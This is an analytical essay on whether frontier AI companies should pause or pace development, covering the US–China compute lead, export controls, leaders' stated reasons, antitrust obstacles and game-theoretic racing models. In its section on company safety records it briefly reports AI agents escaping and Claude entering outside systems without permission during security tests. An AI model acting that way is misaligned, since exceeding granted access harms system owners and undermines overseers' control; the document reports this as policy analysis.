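Published estimates of the lead measure two things, time and computing power. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research group Forethought on 29 October 2026, Avi Parrack argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, which matters more than a few months' lead in research. He expects that as AI improves, more computing power will mean more AI researchers running more experiments at once, and more AI workers in the economy and, if necessary, the armed forces. He concludes that, overall, pacing may slow America only slightly or not at all.

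Other figures for hardware are close to his. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power. In September Bauschard wrote that America had more than ten times as many data centres as China, though he cautioned that sources define a data centre differently. A count of buildings is also a rough guide to the computing hardware inside them.

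Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while America could not. If five American companies split the American total equally, each would still have more than a single Chinese project that used everything China had, but the advantage would fall from nine to one to less than two to one.

Estimates in months are scarcer and vaguer. In January Amodei thought that export controls might give democracies a lead of a few years at most. Eli Lifland, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (AI Futures Project, 1 December 2026), says only that the lead is far shorter than the many years of slowdown he thinks safety requires. Parrack's reference to a few months is the closest thing to a current figure, and he mentions it to argue that it is the wrong measure.

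Whether a lead of a few months is enough depends on what the companies want to use it for. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the concrete demands of AI safety advocates, other than a pause, would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2%. If that meant the companies moved at 98% of full speed, a six-month lead would last 25 years. Competition with China is no reason to refuse measures that would slow the companies so little.

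Amodei's November proposals would cause longer delays. He recommended a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland's group estimates that such a rule, introduced in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts. If the lead over China is only a few months and China does not slow down too, the rule could use up most of it.

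### What Chinese officials and scholars have said

Beijing responded with hostility to Amodei's September essay within two days. Amodei had also asked Washington in the essay to stop selling China powerful chips and the machines that make them, crack down on smuggling, and close off remote access to data centres abroad. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, attributes the reply to China's commerce ministry, while The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) attributes it to the foreign ministry, which it says accused him of fearmongering. Both accounts give prominence to his demands on chips, and an angry reply to those demands reveals little about what Beijing thinks of slowing down.

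President Xi Jinping sounded more receptive when he visited Washington later that month. He said that AI must develop under human control, whereas Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to make good use of their talks on AI and to work together to prevent its misuse, according to The New Indian Express's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). Neither Xi nor Wang offered to slow AI development. A government can support human control of AI while building it as fast as it can, as most American companies have done.

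Five scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai responded at length, and sceptically, to Anthropic's June offer in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). They write, "No state is inclined to voluntarily restrict its capabilities," and warn that a pause resting only on agreement between companies could become a rhetorical weapon in the rivalry between countries. They also doubt that anyone could negotiate one in time, because the models would go through several generations before the talks finished.

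Much of the Fudan scholars' distrust concerns secret AI work in America, just as Amodei worries about secret training in China. On 1 May the Department of Defense announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to run advanced AI on classified military networks. The scholars argue that this moves leading AI work into places where outsiders cannot check it. They also cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic had sent six engineers to the National Security Agency to help the agency use one of Anthropic's models and design offensive cyber operations. They think a company that does this has less authority to call for a worldwide pause on safety grounds.

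The article argues, less convincingly, that thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source projects would escape any pause. Anthropic's offer did not depend on small laboratories, which lack the chips to train frontier models. The article is evidence of how some Chinese academics see the matter, but its five writers do not speak for the government. No leading Chinese developer seems to have said publicly whether it would join a pause, which is a serious gap, since those are the companies that would have to stop.

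### The September summit

The two governments had begun to talk about AI shortly before Xi arrived. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that they had held their first dialogue on the subject during trade negotiations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, had urged both sides to use the September talks to share their fears of losing control of AI and to start discussing how to moderate the pace of its development. It did not expect a treaty, but thought passing up the chance would be more foolish than trying.

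Xi's state visit ran from 23 to 25 September. Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. According to the White House account in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), both leaders would also use Trump's term "super intelligence". On 29 September a Chinese spokesperson said China was willing to continue exchanges through the dialogue, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

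The incident channel, or hotline, could help in an emergency. If a swarm of agents like OpenAI's broke into Chinese systems, American officials could use it to explain that nobody had ordered an attack. But each side chooses what to share over the hotline, so it does not reveal whether a company is training a new model. None of the agreed steps limits how fast either country develops AI. The dialogue matters more for a pause, because the two governments could use it to negotiate one. Amodei applauded these steps in a footnote to his November essay.

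### Would a Chinese promise be worth anything?

Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist whose firm invested early in OpenAI, thinks nobody could trust a Chinese promise to slow down. He may be right, but he is predicting what the Chinese government would do under an agreement that does not exist. He is also objecting to relying on a promise, while Anthropic's June offer relies on verification.

Khosla's doubt is stronger if inspectors are likely to miss violations, but how much a country would gain by cheating depends on how many chips it could hide. If China secretly kept a tenth of its AI chips running during a joint pause, and if we assume, very roughly, that progress is proportional to computing power, it would need five years to close a six-month gap. A one-year pause would therefore be fairly safe if inspectors could find large hidden stocks of chips, even if they missed some small ones.

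Lifland and his colleagues want America to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, without waiting for trust or inspectors, to buy time and show China that it is serious. America would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Communist Party seemed determined to race regardless, America would resume development, as slowly as it could without losing, and look for ways to slow China down.

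The idea has some logic. A country that pauses gives up part of its lead, which makes a pause more believable than a speech, and Beijing might otherwise suspect that American talk of pacing is a trick to keep China behind. The Fudan article suggests that some people in China do suspect this. But a pause would use up the lead at the fastest rate in the table above, and a six-month lead would be gone in six months if the talks dragged on and China kept going at full speed. Beijing might take the pause as a sign of good faith or as a chance to catch up. Nobody has evidence from a comparable case in AI, so Lifland's confidence that a pause would help and Khosla's that a promise would be worthless are both guesses about Beijing's intent.

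Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, doubts that goodwill would be enough. He argues that China will not accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that America must be ready to threaten to throttle China to get a deal. He too is predicting what Beijing would do, but the terms could understandably look bad to China. If both countries dropped to half speed, a China six months behind would take a year to reach the point where America is now, and in a complete freeze it would never get there. Amodei's promise that coordinated pacing would preserve "the United States' lead in AI" helps to win support in Washington but is unlikely to persuade Beijing.

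### Lengthening the lead with export controls

Amodei would rather make the lead longer. He told ChinaTalk that a country can stay ahead either by accelerating or by holding its adversary back, as export controls do. If a chip shortage kept China at three-quarters of full speed while America ran at half, a six-month lead would last two years instead of one.

Anthropic has pressed this case in Washington for some time. Tarun Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before a Senate committee in December 2025, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In an essay on two possible futures for 2028, Anthropic credits American policy with helping to create the democracies' lead in computing power and warns against squandering it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*,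 lists Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security as the three bills that Amodei now supports. Mowshowitz agrees with him that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

The evidence for this approach is better than the evidence for any of the predictions about Beijing's intentions. The gap in computing power is large, several writers put it at about the same size, and chips are physical goods that governments can count and stop at a border. It is less clear how much of the gap export controls created, or how long they can maintain it. *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the opposing view that overly strict controls encourage other countries to develop competing technology, which may end up better than America's. On that view, controls lengthen America's lead for a few years and then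 shorten it. Amodei partly accepts this, since he expected in January that China would eventually make its own chips.

Bauschard raises a different danger, citing a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine. FP Analytics warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. This is speculation too, but it affects how large a lead is safe. Under the formula, a longer lead means more time for safety, but the formula leaves out what the other side might do during that time.

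The controls also make it harder to reach the agreement Amodei says he wants. In November he described the third step of his plan as coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". If Salib is right that Beijing will want something in return for slowing down, relief from those controls is an obvious request. Washington could agree and lose part of the lead that makes it possible to slow down without falling behind, or refuse and perhaps get no deal.

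## How often do they cite distrust, the law or money?

When reasons are counted leader by leader, China is a less dominant reason for refusing to pause than the total volume of published statements would suggest. Amodei mentions China in nearly everything he says about pausing, and he has published far more on the subject than the other leaders.

### Published studies

A brief search found no published count of the reasons AI leaders give for refusing to pause. The nearest study, *Why They're Worried* (2023), drew on conversations with people who had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause. All of them thought AI was developing too fast, but many did not think the pause was realistic, or even the best solution. They had signed to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public. The study has no figures on the people who refused to pause.

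Two papers from 2025 discuss the arguments for racing without counting how often they are made. *Against racing to AGI* quotes Amodei, Altman and Hassabis on how soon they expect human-level AI, and argues against a race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* includes the charge that the race between America and China is largely a fiction, and that many of the people who talk about it stand to gain investment and looser rules from it. On this view, the real race is mostly between American companies.

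### Twenty statements

The first table below covers public statements in which the head of one of the six companies, or someone speaking for the company, gave reasons against stopping or slowing down, or set limits on doing so. In one from October 2026, three weeks after agreeing that the frontier needed pacing, Altman argued that people should accept some risk of misuse, scams and hacks because AI's benefits far outweigh them. *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks* (Revell, 2026) described this as pushing back against Anthropic's call for slower development.

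A statement can contain several reasons, but a reason counts only if the speaker used it against stopping or slowing. Unnamed rivals count as domestic. Saying that nobody could enforce a deal counts as a complaint about compliance. "Both" means that the speaker ruled out stopping alone and also some or all kinds of joint pause, such as one limited to the West. Statements of support do not count, so the "Pacing the Frontier" petition of July 2026 is excluded, even though Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed it, according to Fortune (2026).

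| Date | Speaker | Stopping alone or together? | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pichai | Alone | Domestic rivals |
| April 2023 | Altman | Together | None of the seven |
| May 2023 | Altman | Together | No use for the time |
| July 2023 | Musk | Both | Domestic rivals |
| February 2025 | Amodei (ChinaTalk) | Together | Foreign rivals |
| March 2025 | Amodei (Council on Foreign Relations) | Together | Foreign rivals |
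| June 2025 | Musk | Alone | Domestic rivals |
| August 2025 | Amodei (podcast) | Together | Foreign rivals, money |
| January 2026 | Hassabis (Davos) | Both | Domestic rivals, foreign rivals |
| January 2026 | Amodei (Davos) | Both | Foreign rivals, compliance |
| January 2026 | Amodei (essay) | Both | Domestic rivals, foreign rivals, compliance, money |
| February 2026 | Kaplan, for Anthropic | Alone | Domestic rivals |
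| 2026 | Hassabis (Mallaby's book) | Both | Domestic rivals, foreign rivals, compliance |
| June 2026 | Favaro and Clark, for Anthropic | Alone | Domestic rivals, foreign rivals, compliance |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | Together | None of the seven |
| September 2026 | Amodei (essay) | Together | Foreign rivals, compliance, law, lost benefits, no use for the time (in 2023) |
| September 2026 | Zuckerberg | Together | None of the seven |
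| October 2026 | Altman | Unclear | Lost benefits |
| November 2026 | Amodei (essay) | Both | Foreign rivals, lost benefits |
| Late 2026 | Amodei (on a global freeze) | Both | Foreign rivals, compliance |

Of the twenty statements, four are only about stopping alone, eight are only about stopping together, and seven are about both. The last column of the totals below counts each of the six leaders once. Anthropic's other speakers are grouped with Amodei, and OpenAI's June reply is grouped with Altman.

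| Reason | All 20 statements | Anthropic's 10 | Other companies' 10 | Leaders, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic rivals | 8 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Foreign rivals | 11 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Law | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Money | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Lost benefits | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| No use for the time | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| None of the seven | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Fifteen of the twenty statements cite distrust, meaning rivals at home, rivals abroad or the difficulty of checking on them. Foreign rivals are the most common reason overall, but nine of the eleven mentions come from Anthropic and the other two from Hassabis. More leaders cite domestic rivals than any other reason. Pichai, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei or his colleagues have all done so, while Altman and Zuckerberg cite no rivals, domestic or foreign, in these statements.

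The sample is small and includes only what journalists and the leaders themselves chose to publish. Half the statements come from Anthropic, eight of them from Amodei. Microsoft is missing because neither Nadella nor Suleyman gave a reason against slowing down. Someone else might classify several statements differently. Musk, for example, said in July 2023 only that a pause did not seem realistic, and reading that as a point about rivals is an interpretation. The totals are enough to show that Amodei talks about China much more than his peers do, but a difference of one or two mentions is not meaningful.

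### Why a joint pause might be illegal

The law appears only once in the tally. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, covers agreements between companies, so it applies to a joint pause. It gives a company no sound reason to refuse to stop alone, because that decision involves no agreement.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds automatically, or "per se", including agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output. In a per se case the court does not consider the agreement's benefits, so the companies cannot defend themselves by showing that it made the world safer. A joint pause is, on its face, a promise by competitors to hold back new products, so Felstead, a lawyer at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks a court might well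 treat it as a restriction of output.

Courts may decline to apply the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement, or when an industry could not offer its product at all without some joint restraint (Felstead 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). Sports teams, for instance, have to agree on the rules before they can play. AI companies could plausibly argue that judges have little experience with safety pauses, but they would struggle to argue that they need a pause to sell AI, since they already sell it without one.

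Even under the rule of reason, safety might not be a good defence. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead expects judges to be similarly unreceptive to the argument that competition in AI is itself too dangerous, though he says they might be more lenient when the danger is a catastrophe that would mostly hurt people who are not customers.

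The design of the pause matters too. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their scheme, and Felstead assesses the legal risk of each:

- Each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. This carries little risk.
- The companies sign a contract to pause when a model fails its tests. This is the riskiest version.
- Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells them all to stop when one company's model fails. This is easier to defend, but one company's failure still holds back the others' products.
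- A law requires the pause. Companies that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

A pause between rivals who distrust each other needs firm commitments, a duty to report failed tests, inspections and penalties for cheating. Felstead points out that these same terms would prove to a court that an agreement existed and what it required. An informal understanding would be harder to prove, but companies could break it more easily. Unless a government orders the pause, companies therefore have to choose between a reliable agreement and one they can safely defend in court.

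A sympathetic administration could not remove the antitrust risk by promising not to sue, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also bring cases, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses. Companies have even less protection in Europe. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU abolished individual exemptions from its competition rules in 2004, and that its only comparable protection for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

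Felstead (2026) suggests several remedies in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. An existing law on joint research protects some collaborations from automatic condemnation, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. Congress could amend it to allow restrictions that address a specific danger for a limited time. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could also replace the guidelines on collaboration that they withdrew in December 2024. They opened an inquiry into the subject in February 2026. In its comment to that inquiry, the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, was enthusiastic about collaboration in AI but listed restricting output among the harms regulators should look for. Even people who want looser rules may therefore object to a pause.

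Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific proposal before they carry it out. The procedure is slow and burdensome, but it would be an obvious step for a company that wanted a joint pause and was held back only by the law.

### Who has named the law as an obstacle

Anthropic raised the antitrust problem well before its leaders began to talk about pacing. In a 2024 submission to a US government agency, it asked regulators to explain what kinds of safety coordination antitrust law permits. Amodei therefore did not invent the concern as an excuse in September 2026, although the 2024 request was about coordination in general and did not mention a pause.

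Amodei called some coordination "legally challenging" in his September essay, and he also asked for a narrow waiver that would let competitors talk about safety. According to Constantin's summary, governments would only have to permit these talks, not take part in them.

OpenAI sent mixed signals about the law. *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the company asked members of Congress whether companies could legally coordinate a slowdown. But two days after Amodei's essay, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) describes this as work on safety, and companies can talk about safety without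 agreeing to train fewer models. The law evidently did not prevent the talks, but no one has tested whether it would prevent a joint pause.

Within a week, on 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages and an injunction. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) describes the people potentially harmed as paying subscribers.

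Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs rely on press reports and the executives' public statements, and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that he knew the companies were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent.

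This is roughly the danger Felstead described, but the case has an obvious weakness. As he notes, courts have held that companies do not break this law merely by following each other's lead without an agreement. The September endorsements by Altman, Musk and Hassabis were so vague that it is hard to say what the three men agreed to restrict. That vagueness made them nearly worthless as commitments, but it may now help the companies in court.

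Critics doubt that the companies need an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for one "a ruse". Felstead takes the legal risk seriously but opposes any general exemption for AI companies, because they could use it as cover for ordinary collusion.

### What the leaders admit about money

Amodei is the only leader in the tally who cites money, and both times he was complaining about the wealth working against restraint, not about Anthropic's own needs. The fifth reason is stricter: that stopping would cost the speaker's own company too much. No leader in the tally cites money in that sense.

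In September he came closer to citing money. He warned that "commercial incentives" can drive a race to the bottom, and promised that coordinated pacing would not require companies to sacrifice "commercial advantage". This implies that a company that slowed down alone would sacrifice some. He did not say how much Anthropic could afford to lose, but he said it had tried to put "prudence over profit".

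In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei about commercial incentives but pointed out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, telling investors that it saw more than $30 trillion in potential revenue, and had just reported two profitable quarters in a row. Karpf added in his newsletter (*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the share sale.

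That criticism is fair, but money from a share sale can pay for safety research as well as chips. Anthropic announced its six-week delay the month it went public, so public shareholders did not stop it from slowing down briefly. Shareholders might still object to a year-long delay, because the potential revenue Anthropic advertised to them depends on models that do not exist yet.

Altman came closest to admitting that shareholders can get in the way of safety when he cited safety work as his reason for keeping OpenAI private in 2026. OpenAI already has private investors who expect a return, and he did not say whether they also limit its safety work. Anthropic's 2023 pledge to keep a pause affordable was a similar admission, since a company would not need such a pledge if pausing were cheap.

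Other leaders have been blunter about competition, but not when asked about a pause. Zuckerberg was blunter in his 2025 remark about the risk of being late. In early 2023, when Microsoft launched a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology, Nadella announced that "a race starts today" and promised to move fast. He was talking about the search business and did not mention China.

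Some of the franker remarks come from people leaving the companies. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". He had seen the company's decisions first-hand, but he left after losing arguments over them. His complaint was about OpenAI's priorities, not about whether it could afford to stop.

### Why silence about money proves little

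A leader has good reasons to keep quiet about money. If he said that his company could not afford to stop, critics would accuse him of risking lives for profit, and investors would wonder whether their money was safe. Blaming a reckless rival makes him look responsible. It is therefore hard to tell from leaders' public statements whether their decisions depend on money.

Suppose a leader held back by money would mention it in one statement out of ten, and a leader who was not would never mention it. One statement that doesn't mention money would then be weak evidence that money isn't holding the leader back, lowering a 50% estimate that it is to about 47%. Further statements that don't mention money add less than they seem to, because whatever kept the leader quiet the first time probably still applies.

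Concern about money may also be part of the most widely shared reason, that rivals would carry on. A chief executive who says this may mean that the dangerous models would arrive anyway, or that his customers would leave. Usually both are true, and the eight statements that cite domestic rivals seldom make clear which worried the speaker more. Share prospectuses might reveal more than podcasts, because American law requires a company to warn investors about serious risks to its business.

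The leaders' silence about antitrust law is better evidence, at least until September 2026. The law is a respectable reason not to pause, and a leader who cited it would sound cooperative, because he would be saying that he wanted to work with his rivals but was not allowed to. If antitrust law had stopped the companies from pausing together in 2023, Pichai or Altman could easily have said so. Neither did in the statements above, so it probably was not decisive then. The lawsuit has made later silence harder to interpret, because the plaintiffs are using Amodei's request for a waiver against him, and any careful lawyer would now advise a chief executive not to mention the subject.

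## Would stopping alone really hand the lead to less careful rivals?

Four of the six leaders have said or implied that a domestic rival would carry on if their own company stopped. This sounds like one claim, but it justifies refusing to pause only if at least five things are true:

1. Rivals would continue while the company stopped.
2. They would catch up with it or overtake it.
3. They are less careful than it is.
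4. A company at the front can reduce the danger in ways that a company further back cannot.
5. A lone pause would persuade nobody else to stop.

Any of these can fail separately. If the rivals are just as careful, losing the lead hurts almost no one but the company's shareholders. If a pause would persuade a government to stop everyone, a company that continues loses that chance.

### What the rivals would prefer

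No company stopped after the open letter of 2023. When Anthropic announced its delay in November 2026, OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), but supporting guardrails is a much smaller commitment than postponing a training run. Tencent Technology's Chinese article *“裁判”不想给阿莫迪吹暂停* (2026; roughly, "The 'referee' does not want to call a time-out for Amodei") describes companies that sincerely want everyone to slow down together, though none wants to go first. It also reports Altman's statement that people who think OpenAI would never pause because it fears losing money deeply misunderstand the company.

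Whether a rival would continue depends on what it wants, and three simple games illustrate the possibilities. In each game, two companies with the same preferences choose whether to pause or continue. The numbers show how much a company values each outcome, on an arbitrary scale where higher is better.

| Game | Both pause | Continue alone | Both continue | Pause alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
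| Assurance game | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Deadlock | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

In the assurance game, a company wants to pause if its rival does (for a payoff of 4 rather than 3) and to continue if its rival continues (2 rather than 0). If it thinks its rival will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 4*p* on average and continuing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so pausing is better when *p* is greater than 2/3. Anything that raises both companies' confidence above that level, such as inspections or a record of kept promises, is enough to produce a joint pause.

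Trust is not enough to secure a joint pause in the prisoner's dilemma. Even a company that is certain its rival will pause does better by continuing, because it gets 4 points instead of 3. A joint pause also requires a penalty for cheating. Suppose a company that continues alone expects to lose 1.5 points, allowing for the chance that it isn't caught. Continuing alone is then worth 2.5 points, less than the 3 from a joint pause, so the dilemma becomes an assurance game. Some trust is still necessary, because with these numbers a company should pause only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will too.

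In deadlock, each company would rather have both race than both pause. Even if a company were certain its rival would pause, it would continue, because continuing is worth 4 to it and pausing is worth 2. A large enough penalty would make the companies keep an agreement to pause, but neither would sign an agreement that included one. A government would have to impose the penalty, or the companies would have to change their minds about the danger. A leader in this position may distrust his rivals and say so honestly, but distrust isn't why he continues, since he would do so even if inspectors removed every doubt.

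All three games assume that pausing alone is the worst outcome, which is what the leaders need to show. If a lone pause were worth 2.5 instead of 0, perhaps because it would prompt a government to act, a company in the assurance game should pause whatever its rival did.

### Is the race a coordination problem?

Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, emphatically denies that AI companies are stuck in a prisoner's dilemma. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he said that too many of the people building AI do not want to slow down, since some do not believe in the risks and some may not care. If Anthropic withdrew, he said, those people would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and could hire people who wanted to be at the frontier. He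 compared the situation to being in the wilderness with tigers trying to kill you, where fighting back does not betray a partner.

Karnofsky also considered what would happen if everyone who shares his worries left the AI companies. He expected only a slight slowdown, since others would take over the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome the slowdown but thought the overall result would be bad. He is not neutral, as he says himself, because he works for Anthropic and is married to its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei.

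*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, set out the opposite view earlier and more formally. It describes a possible race to the bottom on safety, in which one company spends less on safety to move faster and its competitors do the same to keep up. They all end up in much the same positions as before, but with more dangerous products. The paper calls this a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by defecting.

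Askell and colleagues use a definition that is broader than the prisoner's dilemma. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by defecting whatever the others do. Their definition requires only that it does better by defecting given what it expects the others to do, so an assurance game between companies that distrust each other also qualifies. Cooperation becomes more likely in either game with more trust, a larger shared gain from cooperating, a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone, a smaller gain from defecting, and a worse result if everybody defects. They also expect cooperation to be easier when companies face the same choice repeatedly, because a company that defects can expect retaliation. But they warn that very fast progress might leave the companies with something closer to a single choice.

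Companies in deadlock gain nothing from cooperating, so deadlock does not fit their account. Karnofsky is describing a mixed game. He said that if everyone thought as he did, the world would probably pause AI development for a time, which means he has the preferences of the assurance game. He believes that his rivals have the preferences of deadlock. A company in the assurance game that faces a rival in deadlock should continue, since it has no reason to think that the chance of a joint pause is close to 2/3.

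Wiblin objected that many leaders might be privately more worried than they admitted. Karnofsky replied that he would be embarrassed if that were true, and greatly surprised if it were true of Musk, Zuckerberg or the people working on AI in China. Fourteen months later, Musk endorsed Amodei's call for pacing, Zuckerberg opposed it, and Berkowitz observed that nothing similar was happening in China. Musk's post committed him to nothing, so it counts only slightly, if at all, against Karnofsky's view. Karnofsky's argument requires only one determined rival close enough to the front to take the lead.

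The two accounts also define cooperation differently. Karnofsky meant slowing down or dropping out, while Askell and colleagues meant spending enough on safety, which companies can do while competing as hard as ever on everything else. A rival could therefore be in deadlock over a pause but willing to cooperate on safety. Zuckerberg seems to be an example, since he rejected a coordinated slowdown in September and signed an accord on monitoring and audits two weeks later.

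### How quickly would they catch up?

In a November passage that StanislavKrym reproduced, Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A leading company that stopped all its work for three months could therefore lose its place to another American company, but probably not to a Chinese one. A partial stop sets a company back less. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay to one stage of training, while its research continues, will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

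A short delay could still hurt a company. Tencent Technology describes a hypothetical company that delays a product by three months for safety checks, only for a competitor to release its next model a week later. Software developers and corporate customers move to the competitor, and investors lose confidence.

These losses need not be permanent. According to the same article, OpenAI's revenue was about three times Anthropic's in 2025, but Anthropic overtook it in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic had started behind, partly because it held back the first version of Claude while OpenAI released ChatGPT. This shows a recovery in revenue, which is not the same as technical capability.

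Askell and colleagues assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but they admit that in many industries it does not. Companies that come later can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes with customers, and wait until the rules are clearer. The three researchers describe their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios, not a prediction.

The main exception is a sudden leap, which recursive self-improvement could conceivably produce. If one company built a system worth many years of ordinary progress, others might never catch up, and that company could use the system to undermine them. A pause of a few months at the wrong time might then matter a great deal. Fear of falling behind is therefore most reasonable when recursive self-improvement is near, which is also when the case for stopping is strongest.

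### Everyone thinks they are the careful one

Felstead points out that each frontier company may believe it is more careful than its competitors and so conclude that it should keep going. A leader's confidence that his company is safer is poor evidence that it is, because he would probably feel just as confident if it were not. People also tend to work at companies whose approach to risk they already find sensible.

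Askell and colleagues record that in 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. This promise would end a race between two careful companies, but only if OpenAI judged the other company safety-conscious enough. OpenAI is unlikely to do so, because its founders created it out of distrust of the alternatives.

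The companies' safety records do not settle the matter either. OpenAI's agents caused the worst known escape of 2026, but according to Tencent Technology, Claude also entered real outside systems without permission four times during security tests that should have been closed. Anthropic's staff eventually searched almost 500 million records to find out what had happened. The incidents count against Anthropic, but it deserves credit for the search, since a less thorough company might have reported fewer problems simply by not looking.

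Even if the objection is right, a company can justify continuing without being the most careful in the world. It only needs to be more careful than whoever would take its place, by enough to outweigh the harm it does by racing. If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI or Google would take its place, not a reckless unknown, so the difference in care may be small.

Suppose Anthropic and one rival are equally likely to build the first extremely powerful system. The risk of disaster is 10% if Anthropic builds it and 12% if the rival does, so the overall risk is 11%. If Anthropic withdraws and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 12%. But if the rival can then take more time, and its own risk falls below 11%, the withdrawal has made the world safer. These numbers are invented, but they show that a leader who says only that his rivals are less careful leaves out how much competing with his company makes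 them less careful.

### The model in "Racing to the Precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and that AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

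A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If *µ* is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

The three looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that gives up a little safety becomes slightly more likely to win, but if it would have won anyway, it has only made its own AI more dangerous. In equilibrium the gain and the loss balance, and every team chooses a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. Adding teams makes each one less likely to win without giving up safety, so each has less to lose by giving some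 up.

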